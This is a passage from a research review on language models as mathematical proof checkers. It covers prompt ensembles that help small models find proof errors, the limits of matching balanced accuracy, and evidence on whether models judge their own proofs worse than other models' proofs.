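Naik and colleagues therefore had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, search for prompts that would help GPT-OSS-120B find specific errors. They used 140 wrong proofs in which GPT-5 mini had marked the errors, using a correct proof and a marking scheme. The search produced 12 prompts. For 137 of the 140 proofs, the model found the error with at least one of them, and with the strictest prompt alone it found the error in 108. Because the model tends to fill gaps in proofs, one prompt told it to repair the proof and then reject it if it had needed repairs.

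This result is weaker than it seems, because the agent refined the prompts on the same 140 proofs and an error counted as found if it was detected with just one of the 12 prompts. A checker that rejected every proof flagged with any of the prompts would also reject many correct proofs. With the same 12 prompts, Qwen3.5-35B found only 90 of the errors.

For practical use, they ran a second search and chose a combination of 12 calls. Five use the same general grading prompt, and the other seven use different prompts that focus on specific checks, such as whether each theorem's conditions hold or whether the proof establishes exactly what the problem asks. The method accepts a proof if at least 8 of the 12 calls accept it. On ProofBench, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and its consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%, on par with the large models.

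Repeating the best single prompt 12 times did worse than voting across varied prompts, even with the most favourable voting threshold. Merging all the instructions into one prompt did no better than an ordinary prompt. Varied prompts make less similar mistakes, so the errors are more likely to cancel out in the vote.

A small model can match a large model's balanced accuracy and still be an inadequate replacement for it. On IMO-GradingBench, GPT-OSS-120B with the 12 calls accepted 86% of correct proofs and 14% of wrong ones, while GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting accepted only 5% of wrong ones. If one candidate proof in ten is correct, about 41% of the proofs that GPT-OSS-120B accepts will be correct. For GPT-5.2 the figure could be as high as 66%.

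Zhou and colleagues found that a weak checker can also match a strong one because neither helps much, which happened on very hard problems and with strong solvers. When a checker can find the errors, it can partly make up for a weaker solver. Filtering with GPT-4o closed about three quarters of the accuracy gap between Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B.

### Judging another model's proofs

A checker's usefulness may also depend on whether it wrote the proof. Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues (2026) report in *TCS-BENCH* that models judge other models' proofs better than their own. Their benchmark has 300 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science. They ran the same proof-writing system on two Google models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash. One model then criticised the other's proof eight times, and the system kept that proof if the critic judged it correct more than half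 the time. Otherwise, the system submitted the critic's own proof.

| Method | Theorems proved, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 162 (54.0%) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 165 (55.0%) |
| Selection by criticism | 213 (71.0%) |
| Perfect selection | 217 (72.3%) |

These figures imply that both runs proved 110 of the theorems and exactly one run proved another 107. The selection method chose the valid proof for 103 of those 107. The critic's mistakes on the 83 theorems that neither run proved did not affect the result, because both available proofs were wrong.

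This is a large selection gain, but it doesn't show that the models judge their own proofs worse. As evidence that they do, Paparas and colleagues report that 93.4% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's acceptances of its own proofs were unanimous across repeated judgements. A perfect judge would also be unanimous, so this figure measures how consistent the model is, not how often it is wrong. They give a better measure for judgements of the other model's proofs. When the critic scores one correct and one wrong proof, the correct one gets the higher score 85% to 90% of the time. A fair comparison would need the same measure for each model's own proofs. Another limitation is that an automatic grader decided which proofs were correct, and it was right on just over 90% of expert-marked proofs.

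Other evidence on self-judgement is mixed. Lu and colleagues found that verifiers accept more wrong answers when the answers resemble their own. Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no preference for proofs from the judge's own model family after adjusting for each judge's general leniency and the experts' marks. However, the experts passed two thirds of those proofs, so the average could hide a tendency to overlook errors in the remaining third.

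### Whether the results conflict

*AdvancedMathBench* found that strong provers reject more wrong proofs, while Naik and colleagues concluded that proof checking doesn't need the strongest models. The two studies have three models in common, and their results for these models are compatible. The balanced accuracies below follow from the verdict rates in *AdvancedMathBench*:

| Model | Undergraduate proofs written | Balanced accuracy as a checker | Wrong proofs rejected |
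|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 53.0% | 66.0% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 71.5% | 49.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5% | 67.0% | 38.7% |

GPT-OSS-120B is far behind the other models at writing proofs, but its balanced accuracy as a checker is within five points of theirs, which agrees with Naik and colleagues. It also rejects the fewest wrong proofs, which agrees with the correlation in *AdvancedMathBench*. Its balanced accuracy is still close to the others' because it accepts nearly all the correct proofs.

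The studies do not show how much of the weakness comes from a lack of mathematical ability. Naik and colleagues argue that small models already have most of the ability they need and that better prompts can bring it out. But their evidence comes from olympiad problems, which need little specialised knowledge. A doctoral-level proof may depend on theorems that a small model knows poorly and that no prompt can supply. Running the same 12 calls on the doctoral-level proofs in *AdvancedMathBench* would test this. If GPT-OSS-120B then rejected about as many wrong proofs as GPT-5.5 without rejecting more correct ones, its weakness would lie mainly in how it approaches the task.
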